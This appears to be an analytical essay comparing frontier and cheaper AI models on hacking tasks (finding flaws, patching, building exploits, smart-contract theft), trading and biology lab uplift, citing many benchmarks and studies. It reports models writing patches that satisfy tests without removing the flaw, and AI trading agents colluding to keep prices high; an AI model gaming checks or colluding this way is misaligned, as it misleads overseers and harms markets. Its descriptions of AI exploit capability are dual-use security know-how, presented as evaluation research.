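Newer models have narrowed the gap in detection further. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported in June that Semgrep and another security company, Graphistry, had tested the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and found that it matched leading American models at investigating security problems and finding flaws. Two months earlier, Semgrep had found that neither open nor closed models could do its whole-file test.

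### Triage

False alarms matter so much because most code is fine. Suppose 100 of FreeBSD's 35,000 kernel files contain a serious flaw, and a model wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. Even if it catches every real flaw, reviewers must read about 3,500 false reports to find 100 true ones. If the false alarm rate falls to 1%, they must read only about 350. A better model can therefore be much more useful even if it finds no additional flaws.

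Mythos Preview seems to have helped most at this stage. Carlini and colleagues report that professional reviewers agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of the 198 reports they checked, although Anthropic had already selected the more serious ones. Anthony Grieco, Cisco's chief security officer, said the model helped experienced staff reduce false alarms, according to Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026).

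One reason is that a model that can write exploits can prove a flaw is real. Anthropic's researchers might have dismissed the FreeBSD flaw after reading the code, because a standard defense should have blocked any attack. Mythos Preview built a working exploit, which showed the defense didn't apply.

Simpler tools can do some of this checking for any model. Software that watches a program run can automatically confirm errors in how the program handles memory. Anthropic sent Mozilla, which makes Firefox, 112 bugs found by Opus 4.6, and all of them were real. No such tool exists for errors of logic, like a login page that lets the wrong person in, because the program appears to run normally.

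Larger or more expensive models aren't always better judges. Fort also tested more than 25 models on a short piece of code that looks vulnerable but isn't. Several small models got it right, while every Anthropic model up to Opus 4.5 got it wrong. This was a single example from a well-known public test, so it is weak evidence about triage in general.

### Patching

Patching has been hard for every model tested. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious, complex flaws. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known way to exploit the flaw and didn't wrongly change anything else. Both had low success rates. They often fixed some of the vulnerable code and left the rest, or added checks that satisfied the tests without removing the cause.

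Being good at exploits doesn't seem to make a model good at secure repairs. Compagna (2026) tested Claude Fable 5, a model in the same class as Mythos, on 200 real repair tasks for the security company Endor Labs. Its code worked in 59.8% of cases but was secure in only 19.0%, which put it in the middle of the rankings. It did solve four tasks that no model had solved before. Both tests come from companies that sell security products, and the first used only six flaws, chosen for their difficulty. Still, they suggest that paying for the best model isn't enough to get a reliable patch.

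### Exploits, and why the benchmarks disagree

In May, Schneier on Security's *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) reported that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested GPT-5.5, which anyone could use, and found it comparable to Mythos. Bruce Schneier, the blog's author, who reportedly advises AISLE, added that a smaller, cheaper model was just as good with more scaffolding. Other tests from the same month showed Mythos far ahead.

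The tests measured different skills:

| Test | What the model has to do | How large the gap was |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (AISI) | Work through a simulated company network, step by step, with nobody defending it | Small between GPT-5.5 and an early version of Mythos Preview |
| CyberGym | Take a description of a known flaw and produce an input that crashes the flawed program but not the repaired one | Small among leading models |
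| ExploitGym | Turn a known flaw into an exploit within two hours, with some defenses switched off | 157 successes for Mythos Preview, 120 for GPT-5.5 and 15 for Opus 4.6, out of 898 |
| ExploitBench | Turn a known flaw in a browser engine into full control, with all the usual defenses on | 18 successes out of 41 for Mythos Preview, 1 for GPT-5.5 |
| XBOW's source-code tests | Find flaws in a website from its code, without trying anything on the live site | Mythos Preview well ahead of GPT-5.5 |

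The Last Ones rewards a model for completing many fairly ordinary steps. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could break into systems with weak security, and planned further tests on networks with active monitoring and stronger defenses. Part of the early confusion came from the version tested. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, explains that the first tests used an early version noticeably weaker than the one Anthropic released to partners in April. In AISI's tests, the April version completed a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, and no other model completed it.

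CyberGym covers 1,507 past flaws, but it tests only whether a model can trigger a crash. The best models are also close to the maximum score, so the benchmark no longer separates them well. Scores also depend on how much information the model gets. noze's *GLM-5.3* notes that in the original CyberGym paper, GPT-4.1 succeeded on 3.45% of tasks with the least information and 17.12% with the most.

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tests what models can do with a security flaw beyond causing a crash. It used 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and gave models a description of each flaw and the code that repaired it. It then measured 16 abilities, from reaching the faulty code to running any program the attacker chooses. Software checked each ability automatically, so a model couldn't pass by claiming success. Every model had 300 turns per attempt.

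Public models usually reached the faulty code and often caused a crash. Mythos Preview gained full control through 18 of the 41 flaws, while GPT-5.5 did so through one, and only with OpenAI's own software around it. A later leaderboard, which includes runs with extra prompts to keep going, lists 21 complete exploits for Mythos and two for GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* reports average scores on that leaderboard of 9.90 and 5.51 out of 16, so Mythos had about ten times as many complete exploits with less than twice the average score.

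Someone with GPT-5.5 might partly catch up by trying more times. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that each model had three tries per flaw in each version of the test. In the main version, GPT-5.5 never reached full control in 123 tries, so its average chance per try was probably below about 2.5%. It could still have succeeded sometimes over hundreds of tries, and it was much cheaper to run. But if its chance was zero for most of the flaws, more tries would have helped with only a few.

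*ExploitGym* shows a smaller gap between the top two models, partly because its main test turns off some of the defenses that make V8 hard to exploit. Both models were far ahead of Opus 4.6, released only a few months earlier. XBOW, a security company with early access to Mythos, found that Mythos had a large lead when models could only read code, but thought the cheaper GPT-5.5 was probably the better choice for most work.

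Epoch AI combined about fifteen of these tests into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend for AI models on it, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Most of the tests measure exploiting flaws rather than finding them, so the index is weak evidence of who finds the most flaws.

By August, newer models showed the same contrast. The Chinese developer Z.ai said its GLM-5.3 model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But it trailed both on ExploitBench, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai had trained the model specifically to find vulnerabilities.

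The top models still perform almost equally well at some kinds of hacking. BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* tests models on 100 web applications without showing them the source code. In late November 2026, Claude Opus 5 led with 22 solved, and Grok 4.6 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash each had 21. The leaderboard included no Mythos or Fable model, so the true gap may be larger. Among the models tested, price and reputation were poor predictors of performance.

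### Results outside the benchmarks

Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026 and credited 271 of them to Mythos Preview. Earlier work with Anthropic, begun in February, had led to 22 security fixes, according to FoxxeLabs' *Mozilla's 271-Vulnerability Fix*. The rise from 22 to 271 is twelvefold, but Mozilla also searched on a much larger scale the second time.

The wider figures also don't separate the effect of a better model from the effect of a bigger budget. Epoch AI found that the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 large organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had just committed up to $100 million in free usage for security work, and an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws.

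Money is a less likely explanation for the attack on HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital documents, meant to resist quantum computers. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review, but nobody had deployed it. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026), Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. Finding it took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* (September 2026).

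HAWK is a good example of a search where one rare success makes up for all the failed attempts. The result also shows how much a single idea can damage a system that many experts considered sound. It doesn't show how a cheaper model would have done with the same researcher and budget, so it is better evidence of what Mythos can do than of its lead over other models.

Newer models have gone well beyond what Mythos Preview did in April. In November, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* described a system that goes through all five stages in the Linux kernel. Some of its agents look for possible flaws, and others analyse, test and patch them. It used GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model that OpenAI makes available only to approved users. The system found 1,724 flaws and built exploits for 948 that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, using at least ten new techniques, as summarised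 in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026). The run cost $1.2 million, or roughly $1,280 per exploited flaw by the count in Kovacs (2026), *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*.

GPT-6 Cyber also scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 48.5% on ExploitGym* (2026), compared with 17.5% for Mythos Preview (157 successes). The ExploitGym paper estimates that only 60% to 70% of the tasks are possible, so GPT-6 Cyber may have solved most of those, if OpenAI ran the test under similar conditions.

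Open-weight models have moved up as well. In June, Anthropic published a study of how fast Mythos Preview could turn published security fixes into exploits. It made 8 working exploits from 18 Firefox fixes, as reported in Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026), although the test ran against the JavaScript engine alone. By November, the open-weight GLM 5.3 could do similar work. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, used it to build exploits for six Firefox releases from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. Each cost about $1,000 and needed only one click from the victim. That is consistent with the lag of four to seven months in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

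### The four questions, stage by stage

| Stage | Is the payoff relative? | Is there a long chain of steps? | Is success cheap to check? | What else sets the pace? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning | Barely | No, a model can take one file at a time | Only by going on to detection | The budget for runs |
| Detection | Partly, since it helps to find a flaw before an attacker does | Usually not, unless the flaw spans many files | Yes for memory errors, no for errors of logic | Reviewers' time |
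| Triage | Partly, since the worst flaws need fixing first | Only if proof requires an exploit | No, unless the model can build the exploit | Reviewers' time |
| Patching | Partly, since attackers may already know the flaw | Often, since the repair has to cover every route | No, because a bad patch can pass the tests | Maintainers, and how fast users install updates |
| Exploit construction | Yes, against defenders and other attackers | Yes | Yes in private, no against a live target | The target's defenses |

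For scanning and much of detection, a cheap model that reads everything is a reasonable substitute for a frontier model that reads selectively. A frontier model is more useful for subtle flaws and errors of logic, where repeated runs of a cheap model may all make the same mistake and no tool can catch it. It can also save work for people with little expertise. One person quoted by Insurance Journal said Mythos finds more than earlier models when the user gives it a weaker prompt.

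In triage, whether the best model is worth its price depends on the cost of reviewers. A large company might pay for it to spare its engineers a few thousand false reports. A volunteer project with no budget may do better with a cheap model and a good scaffold, as long as somebody checks the top-ranked reports. An attacker can be less careful, because one real flaw may be enough and nobody complains about the false ones.

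Patching is a bottleneck, and better detection makes it worse. OpenAI's system produced patches for all 948 Linux flaws it found, but people still have to review the patches and users have to install them. In Anthropic's June study, the median delay between a public Firefox fix and its release was 19 days, which is fast by industry standards. Even a perfect patching model would leave most of that delay in place. In a companion test on Windows, Mythos Preview's slowest exploit took less than six hours.

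Building exploits comes closest to being a task that only the best models can do, though how close depends on what the attacker starts with. When the target is a well-defended program with an unknown flaw, every step has to work, and evidence from ExploitBench and Linux suggests that a frontier model has the advantage. In one ExploitBench case, Mythos Preview built an exploit that worked almost every time, whereas the publicly known ones depended on luck, a difference that matters to an attacker who gets only one attempt.

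Once the software maker has published a fix, an attacker can skip most of the search for the flaw and practise on a private copy, and GLM 5.3 was good enough for that. Most attacks use flaws that are already public, on machines whose owners haven't updated them. So an ordinary criminal may have little need for the best model, but someone trying to break into a fully updated system still has good reason to want it.

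## Does trading reward the best model?

A working exploit is useful whatever models other people have, but a trader profits only by being right about something the price doesn't already reflect. Anyone can earn the stock market's average return by buying a fund that holds the whole market. To earn more, an investor has to hold proportionally more of the stocks that beat the average than the fund does, which leaves other investors with less. Before costs, the amount some investors gain over the average equals the amount others fall short of it, as the economist William Sharpe explained in *The Arithmetic of Active Management* (1991).

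In public tests, models that trade by themselves have shown no skill that we can clearly distinguish from luck. The strongest models haven't reliably done best either, though in theory the best model should be worth a lot to a trader. Trading firms do value frontier models for research, but outsiders can't see how much money that makes them.

### Why theory predicts a large advantage

In *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued that prices cannot reflect everything anyone could find out. If they did, research would earn nothing, so nobody would pay for it, and prices would stop reflecting it. Prices must be wrong often enough for traders to earn back the cost of the research that corrects them. In their model, each trader decides whether to buy information at a fixed cost. As more traders buy it, prices reveal more of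 it to everyone else, so the advantage of buying shrinks. More traders buy until the advantage is worth only what the information costs.

Suppose a frontier model costs a trading firm $1 million a year and would earn its first buyer an extra $50 million. Rivals will buy it too, until each firm's extra earnings fall to about $1 million. A model that anyone can buy should therefore earn a typical trading firm little more than its price, even though a firm without it would fall behind.

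Trading firms will pay a lot for a small lead in speed. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim studied a futures contract in Chicago and a fund in New York that both follow the S&P 500 share index. When the price of one moves, the fastest trader can profit from the other before it catches up. Between 2005 and 2011, the median duration of these opportunities fell from 97 thousandths of a second to 7, but the median profit per opportunity hardly changed. Faster equipment determined who made the profit, about $75 million a year from this pair alone, but competition didn't eliminate it. One company spent about $300 million on a straighter cable between the two cities, which cut the round trip by three thousandths of a second.

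A language model can't itself compete on trading speed, because it takes far too long to answer, and larger models are usually even slower. Its advantage would have to come from judging prices better over hours or weeks.

Even a slight improvement in judgement could be valuable to a firm that trades enough. The contest arithmetic showed that a lead is most valuable when luck has little effect on the result, and luck averages out over many bets. Someone who is right 50.5% of the time has about a 61% chance of being ahead after 1,000 equal, independent bets, and a 99.9% chance after 100,000. The gain also grows with the amount invested. An extra annual return of a tenth of a percentage point is worth $30 million a year to a fund with $30 billion, and $10 to someone with $10,000.

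All of this depends on rivals not having the same edge. If many traders ask the same model which shares are cheap, they will tend to buy the same ones, and the price will rise before most of them can profit. QuantPedia's *Do LLM “Crowds” Produce Investment Signals?* (2026) describes an experiment in which Steven Edwards gave a model 100 different investor personalities and asked each to choose shares. 25 of them produced 88% of the full group's selection, and the group's choices overlapped by 92% with what the model chose without a personality. Traders using the same model would therefore get much the same ideas, even if they told it to think differently.

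### Alpha Arena

Some of the best-known tests used real money. In October 2025, the AI research company Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency futures, which are bets on the price of currencies such as bitcoin. The models had the same instructions and market data, but no news, and could take positions worth up to 20 times their stake. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* says this contest, the first season of Alpha Arena, was meant to test whether a language model could trade systematically with minimal guidance.

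After 17 days, Qwen3-Max had gained 22% and DeepSeek v3.1 had gained 5%. According to Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), the four American models lost heavily, with GPT-5 down 63% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 down 31%. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* reproduces standings from Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, that imply losses of 59% and 42%. The same two models made money in both accounts.

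The second contest, Season 1.5, began in November 2025. Eight models traded tokens that tracked American technology shares, under four sets of rules. Only six of the 32 accounts made a profit, and the $320,000 that Nof1 put in shrank by about a third. Grok 4.20 did best, gaining 12% across its four accounts. Qwen had won the first season with 43 trades, but under one of the new sets of rules it made 1,418, while Grok made 158.

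These rankings are weak evidence of trading skill because they cover only 17 days. The Sharpe ratio, a common measure of that skill, is the yearly return above that of cash divided by how much the return varies. It takes roughly (2/S)² years of results to distinguish a trader with a Sharpe ratio of S from one with no skill, at the usual standard of two standard errors. A ratio of 1 is respectable and takes four years to confirm. Over 17 days, only a ratio above 9 would meet that standard, whereas the hedge fund Millennium reportedly looks for 2.6.

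The losses are more informative than the winners. Sina cites a tally of 11 such contests by the blog Flat Circle, in which the median model made money in only two. Frequent trading also runs up fees whether or not the trader has any skill. Azhang told ThinkAdvisor (2026) that simply handing money to a language model doesn't work yet. (Nof1's business is a system that helps ordinary investors build agents for their own strategies, so that conclusion suits it fairly well.)

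### Five years of technology shares

In late 2026, Jianing Hou, Yuting Song and Kun Gao, from Singapore's research agency A\*STAR and Beijing's Zhongguancun Academy, published a much longer test, *Benchmarking LLM Trading Agents on Multimodal Financial Data*. McMurray reports its main results in *Claude has the best sharpe ratio in AI*. The researchers tested 11 model configurations, each as a team of 20 agents. Twelve agents analysed company filings, market data and social media, and the other eight debated what to do. For one week in each month from 2021 to 2025, each team could buy seven large technology stocks, bet against them or hold cash.

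Buying equal amounts of all seven in the same weeks returned 3.56% a year. Before trading costs, only three models beat that: Gemini at 4.65%, Claude at 4.58%, and the Chinese model GLM. At these rates, $10,000 invested with Gemini would earn about $640 more over five years than the simple strategy, and about $40 more than Claude. Two models lost money, including GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship.

The differences could easily be luck. Claude had the highest Sharpe ratio, 0.716, against an average of 0.27 for all 11 models. With five years of results, the standard error of a Sharpe ratio is about 0.45, so Claude's is within two standard errors of zero. If the models were equally skilled and their luck were independent, we would expect the best to score nearly 1.0. They all traded the same seven stocks, which makes their results more alike, but chance alone could still explain Claude's lead if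 their returns had a correlation of about 0.6 or less.

Many of the models had probably also read about those years in training. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Luna, an older OpenAI model than GPT-6 Astra, how individual shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. Luna got the direction right 75% of the time. Always guessing the more common direction would have been right 53% of the time. For periods after February 2026, which Wang gives as Luna's training cutoff, its guesses had no clear relation to what happened.

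*The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (2026) studies trading around earnings reports and bad news. In one version, Luna had a net result of 12.6 basis points (hundredths of a percent) when it could see company names and 0.3 when it couldn't, although the first figure was within the range of luck. Memorization could also have inflated more favorable results. PYMNTS's *JPMorgan AI Agents Beat Traditional Investment Portfolios in Historical Simulations* (2026) reports that eight of the bank's agents beat both a standard mix of shares and bonds and the bank's own rule-based model, but the tests used past data.

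Memory should have helped the A\*STAR teams, so their poor results are more striking. A five-year test is long enough to identify a trader as good as Millennium wants, and none of these set-ups came close to that standard.

### Skill, luck and holding shares

Wang's own experiment deals with several of these problems. Six models managed simulated portfolios of shares in large American companies through a crash (2020), a falling market (2022) and a rising one (2026), for a total of 91 runs. In some runs the models saw real names and dates, and in others Wang disguised them.

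News appeared only after its actual publication time. This matters because many backtests (trials of a strategy on past data) match news to prices by date, so they treat a report published at 4:05 p.m. as known at the 4 p.m. close. Wang tested a simple rule of buying shares after good earnings news and betting against them after bad news. The rule appeared to earn 32 basis points per trade when news was matched by date alone, but it lost 6.7 basis points with correct times and trades at the next morning's opening price.

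Wang then separated each run's return into two parts. One came from exposure to the market and to styles such as growth shares, and anyone could have earned it by buying a suitable fund. The other, called alpha, is the part that skill could explain. No run had a statistically significant alpha, and the average alpha was −2.3% a year. The agents' trades did about as well as trades in a random share from the same industry on the same day. During the 2020 crash, the agents sold most of their shares near the bottom and bought many of them back too late.

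Wang didn't test any top-tier model, so we can't know from this study how a frontier model would have done. Even the models Wang did test are hard to rank. Two runs of the same model with different random seeds had returns 5.2 percentage points apart on average, and only 8.7 points separated the best model of 2026 from the worst. Claude Haiku 5.5 earned less than the older Haiku 4.5 in both rising markets but did better in the falling one, largely because it held fewer shares.

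Disguising the shares also leaves the question open. *AI cannot pick stocks* (Klement, 2026) describes a Tsinghua University test on Chinese shares that removed identifying information. Between the start of 2024 and April 2026, Qwen 3.6 Plus gained 85.3% and Kimi lost 24.2%, while the index gained 36.9%. These differences could reflect skill or the models' holding different kinds of shares in an unusual market.

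In other studies, general ability was a poor guide to returns. In *LiveTradeBench* (2025), 21 models traded for 50 days in live conditions, and those with high scores on a popular chatbot ranking didn't necessarily earn more. Qian, Peng and colleagues (2025) found in *When Agents Trade* that the software and instructions around a model affected results more than the choice of model did. Guo (2026) also concluded in *Agentic Quantitative Trading*, a survey of the field, that stronger models don't reliably trade better in live markets.

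A small specialised model may do as well as a large general one. In *SOTA*, Liu (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter model to choose strategies for trading options, which are contracts to buy or sell a share at a set price. The model earned 18.3% over six months it hadn't trained on, with a Sharpe ratio of 1.60. Over such a short period the ratio's standard error is about 1.4, so the result could be luck. Leaving news in during the last stage of training turned the gain into a 2.7% loss.

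None of these tests could detect an edge as small as the one a large firm would, in theory, pay for. After a year, the typical standard error of alpha in Wang's runs was 7.2 percentage points. With that much noise, it would take about 20,000 years of trading to confirm an advantage of a tenth of a point, which would be worth $30 million to our imaginary fund. A real fund can hold thousands of positions and would know much sooner, but it has good reason not to publish the result.

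### Data, money and research

People who run large funds tend to say that the model doesn't determine who wins. In Hedgeweek's *No, AI isn't lowering the barrier to entry for quant hedge funds*, Amadeo Alentorn, who heads a $30 billion business at Jupiter Asset Management, says that competing requires data, infrastructure and a lot of capital. Jupiter has collected live data for 20 years. It knows what information was available on any past day and how much its own trades move prices, and newcomers can't buy those records.

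Alentorn has an interest in saying that newcomers can't catch up, but the argument is sound. If every fund can rent the same model, profits will go to whoever has something the others lack. The model still matters, and as in other chained work, it may help Jupiter, whose other steps already work well, far more than it helps someone with a laptop and public price data.

Researchers at trading firms seem to notice a difference between models. McMurray quotes Annanay Kapila, a former trader at Tower Research, as saying that Astra does quantitative research better than any other model Kapila has seen. Astra lost money trading by itself, but it impressed Kapila as a research assistant. Lucas Baker of Jump Trading praised Claude Fable 5.2 for its work throughout a research system, in a comment linked to Anthropic's launch page. Neither remark is evidence about profits, and Baker's is close to advertising.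 Chris Taylor, a partner at a London trading firm, told Hedgeweek that AI tools are most useful for exploring and carrying out ideas that experienced people supply.

One reason to need those people is that trading research lacks an easy, reliable check. A hacker can run an exploit to see whether it works, but when a trader tests a strategy on past prices, a good result may be luck. If a model proposes 1,000 worthless strategies and tests each on one year of data, the best should still show a Sharpe ratio of about 3.2. Having a cheap model make more attempts just produces worthless strategies with better test results.

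Zhang (2026), in *Hard to Fool*, built a system to guard against this. A language model proposes strategies, and separate code tests them in stages, holding back a final set of data that it can use only once. One strategy passed the first two stages with Sharpe ratios near 3, then scored 0.26 on the final data. A frontier model could be worth its price here if it proposed fewer bad ideas, since each one uses up some of the limited unseen data.

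The Citadel Securities forecast that frontier models would stay valuable to a narrow set of firms is therefore plausible for trading. But high spending alone is weak evidence for it, as in any contest.

### Which kinds of misuse need a frontier model?

Trading with a better model than other people have is legal, just as it was legal to lay a faster cable. The losers may still call it unfair, especially if a developer lets only selected firms use its best model. But unlike a trader who manipulates the market or steals, one who wins with a better model hasn't deceived or robbed anyone.

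Manipulation means misleading other traders about supply, demand or value, and it has rarely required much intelligence. Navinder Sarao traded from his parents' house in west London with a customised version of commercial software. He placed large orders that he intended to cancel (known as spoofing), and US authorities said this contributed to the "flash crash" of May 2010. He pleaded guilty in 2016 and forfeited $12.8 million. In 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted one false sentence about explosions at the White House, which any ordinary model or person could write. US shares briefly lost about $136 billion in value.

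A better model might help a manipulator evade the software that exchanges use to spot suspicious trading, because the manipulator is competing directly against that software, but there is little public evidence either way. Trading agents could also be easy to exploit. In Wang's study, the five models that traded regularly all preferred the shares with the most positive news, so someone who planted false good news could partly predict what they would buy. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) examines similar security failures in academic trading systems.

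Collusion between trading programs needs even less. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated markets in which several programs learned to trade by trial and error. The programs had no way to communicate and no instruction to cooperate, yet they earned more than they would have in real competition. Dou and colleagues found two causes:

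- The programs sometimes learned to hold back, and to trade aggressively if a price movement suggested that a rival hadn't. This worked only when there was little enough random trading for them to read the price.
- In noisier markets, aggressive trades that lost money by bad luck put the programs off trying them again. They all learned the same excessive caution, which kept profits high.

These were simple learning programs that kept a table of how profitable each action had been, and they were far less capable than any current language model. A smarter program might avoid the second mistake but be better at the first strategy, so it isn't clear that a frontier model would make collusion worse. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) found that agents based on GPT-4 also colluded, setting prices above the competitive level in simulated markets for goods. A model of that quality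 now costs very little.

US law has trouble addressing this kind of harm because its rules against price-fixing generally require an agreement. The harm also isn't misuse in the sense used here if nobody intended it, but it would be if a firm chose programs because they collude.

Better models clearly make more money when used to steal from financial software. A smart contract is a blockchain program that holds money and moves it automatically, so a flaw in one can let a thief take the money directly. Anthropic's *AI agents find $4.6M in blockchain smart contract exploits* (2025) measured how much models could steal in simulation from 405 contracts that real attackers had robbed between 2020 and 2025. To rule out models remembering the attacks, it separately examined 34 contracts robbed after March 2025. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together exploited 19 of these, for a simulated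 total of up to $4.6 million.

GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 both exploited the same flaw in one case, but GPT-5 took $1.12 million and Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million, because Opus 4.5 found other places where the flaw applied. Counting successes instead of dollars would have missed this difference. The total the best models could steal had doubled about every 1.3 months over the previous year. That rate depends as much on how much money a few contracts held as on the models, since this one case made up about three quarters of Opus 4.5's total.

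Anthropic also ran the models on 2,849 newer contracts with no known flaws. GPT-5 found two it could exploit for a total of $3,694, and the search cost $3,476. So in late 2025 an attacker using one of the best available models would have barely broken even.

Cheaper models have improved a lot since then, and many can probably now do what GPT-5 did. But a thief can empty a contract only once, and its owners can scan it with the same cheap models before they put money in. Finding the flaws those scans miss takes a better model, and whoever gets that model first, thief or owner, has the first chance to exploit or fix them.

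## Does biology reward the best model?

Hackers and traders do nearly all their work on computers, where a model can do much of it for them. But a lot of biology happens at a laboratory bench, where a language model can only provide guidance on what to do next.

How much the best model helps depends on who is using it. Beginners do far better on written biology problems with a general model than without one. But in the largest laboratory trial so far, beginners with models completed the work about as rarely as those with only the internet. Trained biologists seem to gain more, and they provide the clearest sign that frontier models have an advantage. For some problems, such as predicting a protein's shape, the most useful program may be a small specialised one rather than a frontier general model.

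### What the written tests measure

Claims that AI has overtaken biologists often rest on the Virology Capabilities Test, which the biosecurity group SecureBio introduced in 2025. The test covers practical problems in laboratory work with viruses and leaves out explicitly hazardous material. Each question lists four to ten statements, and test-takers must select every true statement and no false ones to get it right. Virologists answered questions in their own specialties and got about 22% right. They could look things up, but couldn't ask a colleague or a language model. The leading model of the time beat 94% of them, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026).

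Scores then rose quickly but have levelled off. Anthropic reported 48% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 57% for Mythos Preview in April 2026, then 58% for Mythos 5.1 in September. Open-weight models are about as good. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) compares 13 of them on the questions that don't involve images. GLM-5.2 led with 56%, while experts got 21%.

| Who answered | Questions fully right | Accuracy on single statements this would imply |
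|---|---|---|
| Novices with only the internet | 5% | 65% |
| Expert virologists | 22% | 81% |
| Novices with mid-2025 models | 28% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48% | 90% |
| GLM-5.2 (questions without images) | 56% | 92% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 58% | 93% |

The last column is a rough calculation that assumes seven independent statements per question. Under strict scoring, one mistake ruins the whole answer, as in a chain of steps, so modest differences look large. The experts and Mythos 5.1 are 36 points apart on whole questions, but perhaps only 12 on single statements.

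On tests like this, frontier models have lost almost all of their advantage. In a related test about laboratory work with human pathogens, all 13 open-weight models scored between 48% and 61%, while experts scored 31%. The 13 included GPT-OSS-120B, the cheap model that did well in AISLE's security tests. They also included Beam, made by Reflection AI, which has some interest in this result because it argues that releasing Beam's weights adds little risk when comparable models are already available.

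It isn't clear why the best scores have stayed just below 60%. The models may have stopped improving at this kind of problem, or some of the remaining questions may have debatable answers.

### Novices at a computer

Zhang and colleagues tested what people with little or no experience with complex biology experiments could do with these models. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, switching between using models and using only the internet. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, did longer computing tasks, usually one each, with or without models. They had up to 13 hours for some tasks. The models included OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the best in mid-2025.

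Access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to 17%, a little more than threefold. The study reports a 4.16-fold improvement (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is a ratio of odds. On the virology test, novices with models slightly outscored the experts. However, the written results come from only ten people, and everyone knew which condition they were in.

The models often did better alone than novices did using them. On a test of molecular biology, the best model scored 49%, and novices with access to models scored 25%. Most of the novices tried to verify what the models told them, and may have rejected good answers.

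In one virology task, the models gave no measurable benefit. Participants scored 53% with them and 58% without. Everyone in that task had received the research paper that described the solution, so a model had less to contribute. A mistake in the instructions also affected the task. The result suggests that much of a novice's uplift comes from finding the right information, and that the uplift shrinks when the comparison group already has a good source.

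### Novices in a laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested the same generation of models in laboratory work. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little laboratory experience, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the models' usual safety filters turned off. The others had only the internet. Everyone first had safety training and a four-hour introduction to using language models. For each task, they got a goal but no instructions on how to reach it.

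The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks that use a harmless virus to model part of the work of producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with models succeeded (5.2%), and so did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The difference is well within the range of chance (P = 0.759).

With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Its designers had expected success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that models multiply the chance of success in a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The results are therefore consistent with anything from a slight handicap to a sizable benefit, but a very large benefit is unlikely.

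There were some signs that the models helped. People with models got further in 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In the cell culture task, which involved keeping cells alive and growing, 69% of them succeeded, compared with 55% of people without models, and they finished about six days sooner.

Several things could explain why high scores on written tests didn't lead to success at the bench:

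- Experts write the test questions, in technical language and with the relevant facts included. A novice has to notice the problem, describe it and recognise a wrong answer.
- The models made mistakes. In a task that involved assembling DNA, they often recommended the wrong sequences and materials. People with models asked for materials sooner, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones.
- Some skills are easier to copy from a demonstration. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model.
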